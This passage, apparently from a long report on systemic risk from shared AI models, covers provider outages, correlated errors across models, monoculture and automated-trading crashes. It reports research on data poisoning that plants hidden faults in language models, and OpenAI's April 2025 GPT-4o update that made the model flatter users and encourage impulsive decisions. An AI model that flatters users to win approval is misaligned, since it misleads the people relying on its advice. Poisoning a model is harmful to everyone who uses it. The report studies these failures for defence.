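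These figures do not show that Claude was almost 20 times less reliable than ChatGPT, because the threshold for each service was ten times its own median number of daily reports. Hardly anyone reported problems with Claude until mid-July 2025, when its use was growing, and those quiet months make up about 41% of the period. They lower the median to the level of one of Claude's quietest days since July, so ten times the median was easy to exceed once Claude had many more users. ChatGPT's threshold was high because it already had a large audience. It had four of the five largest days in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but few of its days exceeded ten times its median.

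User reports are good at showing when people notice a problem, and a sudden peak for one service is strong evidence that something has gone wrong. They cannot identify the cause, since a person who sees an error in ChatGPT cannot tell whether the model, the cloud region or Cloudflare has failed. They also miss much of the harm to businesses. An insurer's claims software does not send reports to Downdetector when an API stops responding, and a customer who receives a plausible wrong answer has no reason to report it. Tauschek recommends automated tests of the exact model and API that a company uses, which would give that company better information.

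### What a second provider is worth

Overlapping failures would slightly reduce total downtime in the chain behind the furniture shop's assistant, because two services would be down in the same hour instead of different ones. When a service has a backup, however, an outage happens only if both are down at the same time, so overlapping failures cause the outage.

Suppose a company can use either of two providers, each of which is down 0.5% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or about 13 minutes. Now suppose a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a power failure at a data centre they both use. That shared cause takes both down for 0.05% of the year, or about 4.4 hours. Independent failures that overlap add about 11 minutes, for a total of about 4.6 hours.

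| Share of downtime with a common cause | Both providers down, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |
| 100% | 44 hours |

Even in the third case, the backup is valuable, since a single provider would be down for 44 hours. But adding a third provider exposed to the same common cause would cut downtime by only about 11 more minutes, while removing the common cause would cut it by over four hours.

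Such causes can be hard to see from outside. Tauschek recounts that in June 2025, Google Cloud copied a policy with blank fields to its systems worldwide within seconds, which triggered a software fault that lasted about three hours. Several Cloudflare services also failed, including one for running AI models, because they relied on a storage system that depended on Google's cloud.

The calculation also assumes the switch is instant. If the first provider's 44 hours of downtime come from 44 one-hour outages, and each switch takes six minutes, the company loses another 4.4 hours a year. Cornelißen notes that a company can switch in minutes if the model's address is in a settings file, but may need half a day if the address is written into the program.

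Some evidence supports the claim in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most developers keep a backup provider ready. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, says businesses increasingly rely on several AI providers as a fallback, and LiteLLM, which lets developers switch between providers, is installed millions of times a week. But developers can install such software without setting up a backup, and a backup provider may not have enough capacity for everyone who switches to it. Tauschek advises companies to test the second model on their real work and to keep enough capacity under contract, and observes that many organisations still treat AI services as if they were always available.

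The outages of 3 September tested backups, and some failed. Duke IT's *AI* (2026) shows that Duke University, which offered its staff and students both OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, had trouble with both that morning. This case does not refute the claim, because companies whose backups worked had no reason to publish anything. Still, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* itself advises insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now, since too many customers could claim at once. That advice would make little sense if most backups could absorb a major outage. The claim may well describe what developers intend, but it is weak evidence that their products would keep running.

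Cornelißen suggests that the most independent backup is a model on the company's own hardware. It will be weaker than the best hosted models, but it can write summaries and do much other routine work during an outage.

### Wrong answers that look like success

A failover system switches to a backup when it detects a failure, usually from an error code or a reply that takes too long. A model that gives a wrong answer still returns it promptly with a success code, so the gateway passes the answer on instead of switching to the backup.

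Both AWS and Cloudflare had failures of this kind during their outages. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned. The site was designed to bypass a system that checks customers' accounts if that system failed. But the system returned invalid answers instead of errors, so the bypass did not start, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

At Cloudflare, the oversized file crashed the newer version of the traffic software, and the crash alerted engineers at once. The older version kept running without reporting an error but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots turned away large numbers of real people.

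Switching providers can itself cause wrong answers. A backup model may respond differently to the same instructions, or return a date or an amount in a form that the application misreads. Automatic checks can catch a missing field or an impossible date, but not a wrong but believable delivery date.

A company can look for such errors by sending the model questions with known answers. Suppose it sends 100 an hour, and the model normally gets 5% wrong. If a fault raises this to 7%, the company will see about seven mistakes an hour instead of five, which could easily be chance. After a day it will have seen about 168 instead of 120, which is a clear sign of trouble. By then, customers will have been getting extra wrong answers for a day.

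## How far can one flaw in a shared base model travel?

A company that tests its AI model with known questions sees only its own errors. If the fault lies in the base model, other firms' products built on it may be giving the same wrong answers at the same time. How far the flaw spreads depends on what each firm has added to the model and on whether rival models have the same flaw.

### From base model to product

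Customers seldom use a base model without adding something to it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) sorts these additions into five kinds. Some supply information, such as a search through a company's documents. Some change the model's behaviour, such as fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task) or a system prompt (standing instructions that users usually don't see). The other three kinds bring in the user's history, block certain inputs or outputs, and change the format of the answer. Any of these additions can amplify, weaken or cancel a flaw in the base model.

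Suppose a base model reads dates in the American order, so it takes 3/4/2026 to mean 4 March, and a British insurer builds a claims tool on it. Fine-tuning the model on thousands of the insurer's own claims with correctly labelled dates will probably remove the flaw from that tool, but fine-tuning it only to write polite letters probably won't. A filter for offensive language won't catch the mistake, and neither will a check for impossible dates, because 4 March is a real date. A clerk may catch it, but only by comparing the model's summary with the original form.

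This flaw would also be easy to miss in testing. The model gets 25/4 right, because there is no 25th month, and the order doesn't matter for 4/4. It gets only 132 dates in the year wrong, so a tester who tried three random dates would miss the flaw about a quarter of the time.

Additions to a base model can create problems as well as remove them. In an example from Neumann and Singh, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. The system retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a second AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and the passing complaint leads to a formal report. Each supplier usually sees only its own part of such a system.

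Neumann and Singh make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often flaws survive adaptation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence by comparing the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. Two of Meta's Llama models, one for text and a related one that also handles images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. In the larger of two test collections, sharing a base architecture raised this rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for accuracy, company and other features. Adaptation therefore leaves many errors in place, although these tests did not include a finished product's filters and human checks.

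Human checks can fail too, as they did with the ETS English tests. Some firms use a second AI model as the checker. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. Some judges especially overrated models from their own company. The British insurer would gain little from a checker that also read dates the American way.

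### Flaws from training data

A flaw can also enter through the text that developers train the base model on. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training text to give a model a hidden fault. They found that about the same small number of documents could poison models of quite different sizes, even though the larger models had trained on much more clean text.

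The experiments suggest that developers can't rely on a large volume of training text to dilute poisoned documents, and have to check where their text comes from. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the text, which would make large models harder to poison. The experiments used a harmless fault and models much smaller than today's leading ones, so they don't show that a dangerous fault would survive a leading developer's full training and testing. If two developers collect the same public web pages, the same poisoned documents could reach both, and a customer who used one company's model as a backup for the other's might find the same fault in both.

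### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had spread in about a day and was fully removed roughly four days later. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but that failure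 was much easier to notice than flattery because it crashed computers.

OpenAI combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

The update also went through a limited form of staged release. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. Measuring whether users like the answers is a poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds to stop a launch.

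OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance. A firm whose staff used ChatGPT for advice would have had no particular reason to check that week's answers more carefully.

### When the best model for each is worse for all

The GPT-4o update affected one company's users. In a monoculture, a flaw can also reach the users of rival companies' models. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan gave the standard theoretical argument against monoculture in 2021. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, summarises their argument that a group's overall welfare can fall when all its members adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than anything each had before.

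As a simpler example, suppose the bank that sends a payment and the bank that receives it both check for fraud, and a fraudulent payment succeeds only if both miss it. With separate systems, each bank misses 15% of frauds. If the misses are independent, 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of frauds succeed. Both banks then switch to the same better system, which misses only 10%. Each bank now catches more fraud on its own, but both miss the same payments, so 10% of frauds succeed, more than four times as many as before.

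Monoculture can also concentrate errors on the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a measure of this called outcome homogenisation, which Bommasani and colleagues introduced in 2022. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject one good applicant in 1,000, but if they use the same model, all three reject 100 in 1,000. An auditor who examined each lender separately would find a 10% error rate in both cases. In 2023, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues studied commercial AI services and found that some people got a wrong result from every one. Improvements to individual services rarely helped them.

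The systemic risks chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has sections on labour markets and human autonomy, but none on single points of failure, which are parts whose failure alone can stop a whole system.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using several providers helps only if their models fail on different questions, or at least give different wrong answers. Kim and colleagues tested this with two public collections of model answers. The first had 71 models and 14,042 questions, mostly with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The second had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

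Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer who used one as a backup for the other would have had almost no protection against wrong answers, and could not have learned this from any contract.

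Two studies from 2026 found that models often fail together in practical work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. The programs often failed on the same inputs, though programs from different models did so less often than programs from the same model. Voting among the programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

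The main objection to such figures is that models may agree because some questions are hard and some wrong answers are tempting. Two students who have never met may both miss the hardest question in an exam and choose the same wrong answer. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used, with a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each answer option is. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases models agreed slightly less than expected. Garg and Raghavan had earlier worked on the case against monoculture, Garg with Kim and Raghavan with Kleinberg.

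But their second experiment showed that the correction can hide a real monoculture. OpenAI's models seemed almost unrelated when analysed alone, but their similarity became visible as models from other companies were added. The method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so if every model in the sample shares a blind spot, it counts the affected questions as hard. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right for the leading commercial models.

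A measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models can help. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had also been answered by 100 people. If the models had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, almost the same as the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained at most about a third of the shortfall across three datasets. However, people and models may find different questions difficult, and some of the answers counted as errors were on questions that also divided people.

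If an organisation's backup model fails on the same patients as its main model, it gives them no protection, whether the cause is hard cases or similar training. The remedy depends on the cause, since a less similar model will help only if similar training is the problem. Hard cases need a better model or a person who can recognise them.

### Are models becoming more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that better models share more errors, which suggests that the problem will grow. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found the same pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The rest was more strongly correlated between more capable models. The seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so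 the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations.

In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) studied how models and readers choose the most important sentences in a web page, a task with no correct answer. They compared 18 models with 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made for their own purposes. On their scale, zero is the agreement expected from sentence position and length alone. Agreement was 0.040 between two readers, 0.056 between two models from 2024, and 0.178 between two models from 2026. The gap between models and readers depends partly on how the highlights are sampled, and a fairer procedure halved it for one prominent pair. The rise between generations is harder to explain away, but the newer models were often larger too, and the study can't separate the effect of generation from that of size.

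Other evidence is mixed. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 105 models each had to pick one answer from many equally good ones, and 95% of the answers in one category were "oak". There was no general trend across releases after allowing for the class of model. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional, while the latest Claude models became less so. In the models whose training stages were public, fine-tuning on example answers caused the largest shift towards the common choices. Fine-tuning can remove a particular flaw, but it may also make models from different companies more alike.

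*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) asked models to measure qualities such as clarity and evasiveness in company calls. Scores from newer OpenAI and Google models matched each other more closely than their predecessors' scores did, but on one measure the correlation was still only 0.61. Models seem to be converging on several tasks, though unevenly, and two leading models are still far from interchangeable.

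### Counting independent decision-makers

The effective number of independent decision-makers expresses this overlap as a single figure. Suppose N models estimate the same quantity. Each has an error with the same variance, v, a measure of how widely the errors spread, and any two errors have an average correlation of r. If the errors were independent, the average of the N estimates would have a variance of v/N. Correlation adds to this, because each error also moves with the N − 1 others. The variance becomes

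v × (1 + (N − 1)r)/N

The average of n independent estimates has a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as reliable:

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

The effective number of independent models, n, equals the total number of models, N, when the correlation r is 0, and falls to 1 when r is 1, regardless of N. For large N, n approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5, a million models are equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

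In Guneet Kohli's experiment, r was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent models. Adding more models like them could never raise this above 2.6. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software were worth about 1.6. The formula describes averages, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it applies exactly to raw errors only if they all have the same variance. The formula is a good guide to redundancy but doesn't directly predict how often a majority vote will be wrong.

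Saurabh Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, applied the formula to a market in which AI agents manage money for millions of clients. Here r depends on three quantities:

- H, the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider
- c, the correlation between the views of different providers' models
- h, the share of the variation in views that comes from each client's personal circumstances

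Two clients with the same provider share all of the model's view, and two with different providers share only c of it. The average is H + (1 − H)c, which is the same as c + (1 − c)H. Only the share 1 − h of each view comes from the model, so

r = (1 − h) × (c + (1 − c)H)

One provider has 80.5% of consumer chatbot use, and the sum of all the squared market shares, H, is 0.66. With c = 0.48 and h = 0.4, r is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.494, so the effective number, 1/r, is about 2.0. Businesses that buy models through APIs spread their spending more evenly, which gives an H of 0.28 and an effective number of 2.7. With perfectly diverse providers, H would be zero, but the effective number would still be only 3.5 because the models would still have much in common.

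Of the three inputs, only H comes from market data, and these cover chatbot use and API spending in general, not financial advice. Kohli thinks that the true concentration among consumers is higher, because several products run on the same underlying models. The value of c comes from Ross and colleagues' experiment, in which about half of the variance in the models' remaining behaviour was common to all of them. It is a measurement, but of seven models in simulated trades. Kohli gives no source for h, and the result depends heavily on it. Elsewhere in the paper h ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, and putting those values into the formula gives:

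| Market | H | Effective number, h = 0.2 | h = 0.4 (Kohli's main case) | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots | 0.66 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 12 |
| Business use through APIs | 0.28 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 16 |
| Perfectly diverse providers | 0 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 21 |

The figure of 2.0 is therefore an illustration, not a measurement of the market. It is safer to conclude that adding clients or providers can't raise the effective number beyond some limit, since this holds for any fixed c above zero and h below 1. Kohli then uses a market simulation to test whether such agreement causes crashes.

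The effective number also does not give the reach of a particular flaw. A fault found only in the largest consumer provider's model would reach 80.5% of clients, while a fault in only one of ten equal providers' models would reach 10%. Diversity among providers protects well against faults like these, which are confined to one provider's model, but a fault common to every provider's model would reach all clients in both markets.

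Choosing models for their differences can help somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models wrote their answers to open-ended questions, using file compression to detect shared patterns. They picked groups of five models whose writing had little in common. In a majority vote on other tests, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The method needs only the models' answers, so a customer could use it without knowing how the models were trained.

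### The case for sharing

A widely used model also has advantages. More people test it, more researchers study it, and its provider can afford better safeguards than a hospital that builds its own. If the provider hosts the model, one repair can help every user. OpenAI removed the April GPT-4o update for all of ChatGPT's users within days, while most PHP services were still running affected versions the day after the emergency fix. A firm that has downloaded a model and fine-tuned its own copy has to make the repair itself. Hosted updates can also spread flaws, as the GPT-4o update did, even though OpenAI had intended it as an improvement.

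Some philosophers reject part of the case against monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that monoculture makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and finds that concerns about people's control over their own prospects count both for and against it.

Kim and colleagues' hiring experiment partly supports both sides. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and assumed that each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. With rankings from the language models, about 20% got none, even when the firms used different models. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable. But when each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates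 had more offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely under random rankings. The firms did best with the latest models from different companies, which were more accurate than randomly chosen models but also more alike.

Sharing a model can reduce the average harm and still make the worst case worse. Suppose 100 clinics each use a different model, and each model has a 2% chance of a serious fault in a given year. On average, faults affect two clinics a year, and they almost never affect more than ten. If all the clinics move to one better-tested model with a 1% chance of a fault, the average falls to one clinic a year, but about once in a century all 100 fail together. If harm is proportional to the number of clinics affected,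 the shared model is the better choice. But patients from two failed clinics can go to the other 98, while patients have nowhere nearby to go if all 100 fail at once.

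## How fast can automated trading turn an error into a crash?

In a financial market, each sale can move a price that all the other traders watch. One firm's error can therefore reach firms that share no supplier or software with it, sometimes within seconds. By contrast, if 100 clinics share a faulty model, a wrong answer at one does not change the model's answers at the others.

### How selling leads to more selling

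At any moment, a market has a set of bids, which are offers to buy at stated prices. A large sale uses up the highest bids first, so the price falls as the sale goes on. Traders call a market liquid if it has enough bids and sell offers to absorb a large trade without much change in price.

A falling price can trigger further sales that nobody decides on at the time. Some investors leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a set level, and some funds reduce their holdings by rule when prices become more volatile. The firms that normally buy from such sellers may withdraw their bids because they expect to lose money on whatever they buy. With fewer bids left, the next sale lowers the price more.

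Saurabh Kohli, whose estimate of how many independent models stand behind AI investment advice came up earlier, also gives a formula for this loop. Let κ, the loop gain, be the further fall that each 1% fall causes through automatic selling. Then

total fall = first fall/(1 − κ)

The total fall is the same sum as in the branching model, with κ in place of R. Suppose automated traders sell $40 million of shares for every 1% drop, and it takes $100 million of selling to push the price down 1%. Then κ is 0.4, and a first fall of 4% grows to 6.7%. If half the buyers withdraw, $50 million of selling pushes the price down 1%, so κ doubles to 0.8 and the same first fall grows to 20%.

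The crash of October 1987 involved such a loop. US share prices fell by more than 20% on 19 October. A handful of institutions did a large share of the selling, using portfolio insurance, a formula that limited an investor's losses by selling as prices fell. Kohli estimates that $60–90 billion was managed this way at the time. The formula made sense for one investor, who could count on others to buy, but it worked badly when many investors followed it at once.

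### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within half an hour. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days later, but did not publish their final report, with a full explanation, until 30 September.

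Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that investors use to bet on the S&P 500 share index or to protect against a fall in it. By 2:30 p.m., buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares. It used a program that aimed to sell a number equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

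Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold very little at a time. By 2:41 they had built up about 3,300 contracts and began to sell them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster too, because it set its sales at 9% of the volume. For example, the program would sell 1,800 contracts in a minute when the volume was 20,000. If high-frequency traders raised the volume to 100,000 by passing contracts back and forth, it would sell 9,000, even though hardly anyone new wanted to keep them.

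| Time (p.m., New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell what they have bought, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading, with about $58 million of bids left |
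| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 2:47 | The Dow Jones index of large companies reaches its low, almost 1,000 points down on the day |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

A $50 million sale would have used up less than 1% of the bids available in the morning, but most of the bids remaining at 2:45.

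Traders who profit from price gaps spread the fall from futures to shares by buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Many firms had set their share-trading programs to pause after a sudden move so staff could check whether the prices were real. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders could then be filled only at token bids that nobody had expected to use, and shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly traded at one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from their 2:40 level.

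FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* describes the Dow losing 1,000 points in 20 minutes. That slightly exaggerates the speed, because the index had already lost about 270 of those points by 2:30 p.m.

### Disputes over the cause

The official explanation began with a single large sale, but the size of that sale cannot explain the crash without the shortage of bids. CME Group, which runs the E-mini's exchange, objected that the fund company had sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME had an interest in defending its market, but the regulators' own figures support its objection, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts by 2:45. The same program did no visible damage once buyers had returned.

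*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) concluded that high-frequency traders, who got much of the public blame, did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The paper sorted the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that day into six groups, such as high-frequency traders and long-term buyers. The later version of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) compared 6 May with the three days before and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell.

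This finding suggests that buyers losing their nerve was only part of the cause. Share-trading firms did withdraw, but the most active traders in the E-mini behaved as they did on any other day, so a test of their programs on a normal day would have found nothing wrong. These traders had never been willing to hold much, and the 3,300 contracts they built up were about 4% of what the fund company wanted to sell.

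Late data were also suspected of causing the crash. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) reports that from 2:44 p.m. the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 or more seconds late. These delays cannot have started the crash, because the E-mini had been falling steeply since 2:41. But they may have led some firms to conclude that their data were wrong and that they should stop trading.

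Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, stress that trading in the United States is split among many markets. In the official account, traders who exploit price gaps between markets carried the fall from futures to shares. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this kind of trading broke down just before the worst of the crash, which cut sellers of futures off from buyers in the share market. Both accounts could be true at different moments in the crash.

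In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with misleading other traders by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. Prosecutors said his program ran for much of the day of the crash but stopped at about 2:40 p.m. It may have weakened the market, but it was not running during the steepest fall.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Nobody has shown that any of the main programs in the Flash Crash malfunctioned. A program did malfunction badly at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, but no market crash followed. The SEC described the incident in a 2013 order against the company.

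In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched that program on. Years earlier, Knight had moved the function that signaled to the program when an order was complete, so once switched on, the program kept sending orders.

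The market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August. Over the next 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, engineers suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old program then started on those servers too.

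Knight's orders moved some prices sharply. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But the effects on the market as a whole nearly cancelled out, because Knight's net purchases of $3.5 billion in some stocks were close to its net sales of $3.15 billion in others. Other traders also had a strong incentive to take the opposite side, since the program was buying high and selling low. Outside investors rescued Knight with $400 million a few days later, and it merged with a rival in 2013.

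The two cases suggest that the size of a crash depends less on the size of the software fault than on whether the resulting trades all push the market in the same direction and whether they prompt others to sell.

### Halts, price bands and order limits

The five-second pause on 6 May 2010 was a circuit breaker, which the exchange's software triggers when waiting stop orders would push the price too far at once. Five seconds is long enough for programs and traders to enter new bids, though too short for a committee to meet. The recovery began right after the pause, which is good evidence that it helped, though from a single case.

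The United States introduced market-wide trading halts after the 1987 crash. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the market never reached. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its low, so today's rule would have halted trading.

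Price bands apply to single shares. A large company's shares normally cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can sell below $38, let alone for one cent. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. FOW notes that after the Flash Crash, a US advisory committee proposed extending the temporary measures already in place. Price bands replaced those measures in 2013 as a trial, and the SEC made them permanent in 2019.

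Pre-trade limits stop a bad order before it reaches the exchange. The SEC had required brokers to have them since 2011, and it fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the program almost at once.

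Such limits partly worked at Citigroup in London in May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank in 2024, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell gradually over the day, and the trader cancelled the order after it had sold $1.4 billion. Several European share indices dropped briefly. The controls and the gradual selling kept over 99% of the order out of the market, but the amount sold was still 24 times what the trader had intended.

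Market-wide halts have a more mixed record. US trading stopped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but on one of those days the S&P 500 still closed down 12%. A halt gives people time to check the news, and if the news is bad they will keep selling. In January 2016, China introduced halts at falls of 5% and 7%, then suspended them within a week, after they closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them.

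Pausing one part of a market can also cause trouble elsewhere. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times. Traders struggled to value funds that held many different shares because they could not get current prices for the paused shares. Some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

### Would AI make a crisis faster?

The trading programs of 2010 were already faster than people, so AI could add little to the speed of a single trade. But it could speed up decisions that people still make, such as whether bad news is serious enough to justify selling everything. Kohli cites a 2025 paper in which Danielsson and Uthemann use game theory to argue that AI makes financial crises faster and more severe, because AI systems use the same data, they act quickly, and each has more reason to sell when it predicts that the others will.

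To illustrate the third reason with invented numbers, suppose a fund can sell a bond today for 97 or wait, in which case the bond will be worth 100 if other funds stay calm and 80 if they rush to sell. The fund does better on average by selling if the chance of a rush is above 15%, since 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 80 = 97. If every fund makes this calculation, a rumour that raises their estimate of that chance from 10% to 20% makes them all sell, even if nothing is wrong with the bond. AI systems could make that decision within minutes, whereas human managers might take days, during which a central bank could calm them.

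The argument depends on AI systems expecting the worst of each other at the same time. Speed can also help, because a program that detects a bargain can buy just as quickly, and fast buyers contributed to the recovery in 2010. Danielsson and Uthemann's result comes from a theoretical model, and no crisis has yet tested it.

Experiments support the idea that models would often make similar trades. Ross and colleagues' seven models shared about half of their variation, and they call this shared part a risk floor because an investor can't remove it by spreading money among providers. With such a floor, Kohli's formulas imply that typical swings in the models' combined demand would shrink by only about a fifth if consumers moved from today's concentrated mix of chatbots to ten equal providers. Kohli also cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which language models' forecasts of share returns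 followed recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. Advisers that forecast this way would tend to sell after prices fell.

### A simulated market of AI advisers

Similar opinions do not necessarily cause a crash. Kohli tested the connection with a simulated market of 20 large US companies, using share returns from 1990 to 2022. Each client has an AI adviser that forms a view of the shares, chooses a portfolio and trades. A risk check also runs every day. Half of the clients have a rule that reduces their shareholdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% have a rule that halves them after a loss of more than 15%. The advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models.

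Kohli mainly measures how far the advisers themselves push down the whole market over five days, using the fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. This fall was 0.62% when advisers managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. It grew roughly with the square root of their share because, in the model, each additional sale moves the price less than the one before.

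The advisers caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by traditional automated advisers with the same views, which checked each client only once a month, on different days. The exact ratio is uncertain. At a 5% share, it was 1.82, give or take 0.79.

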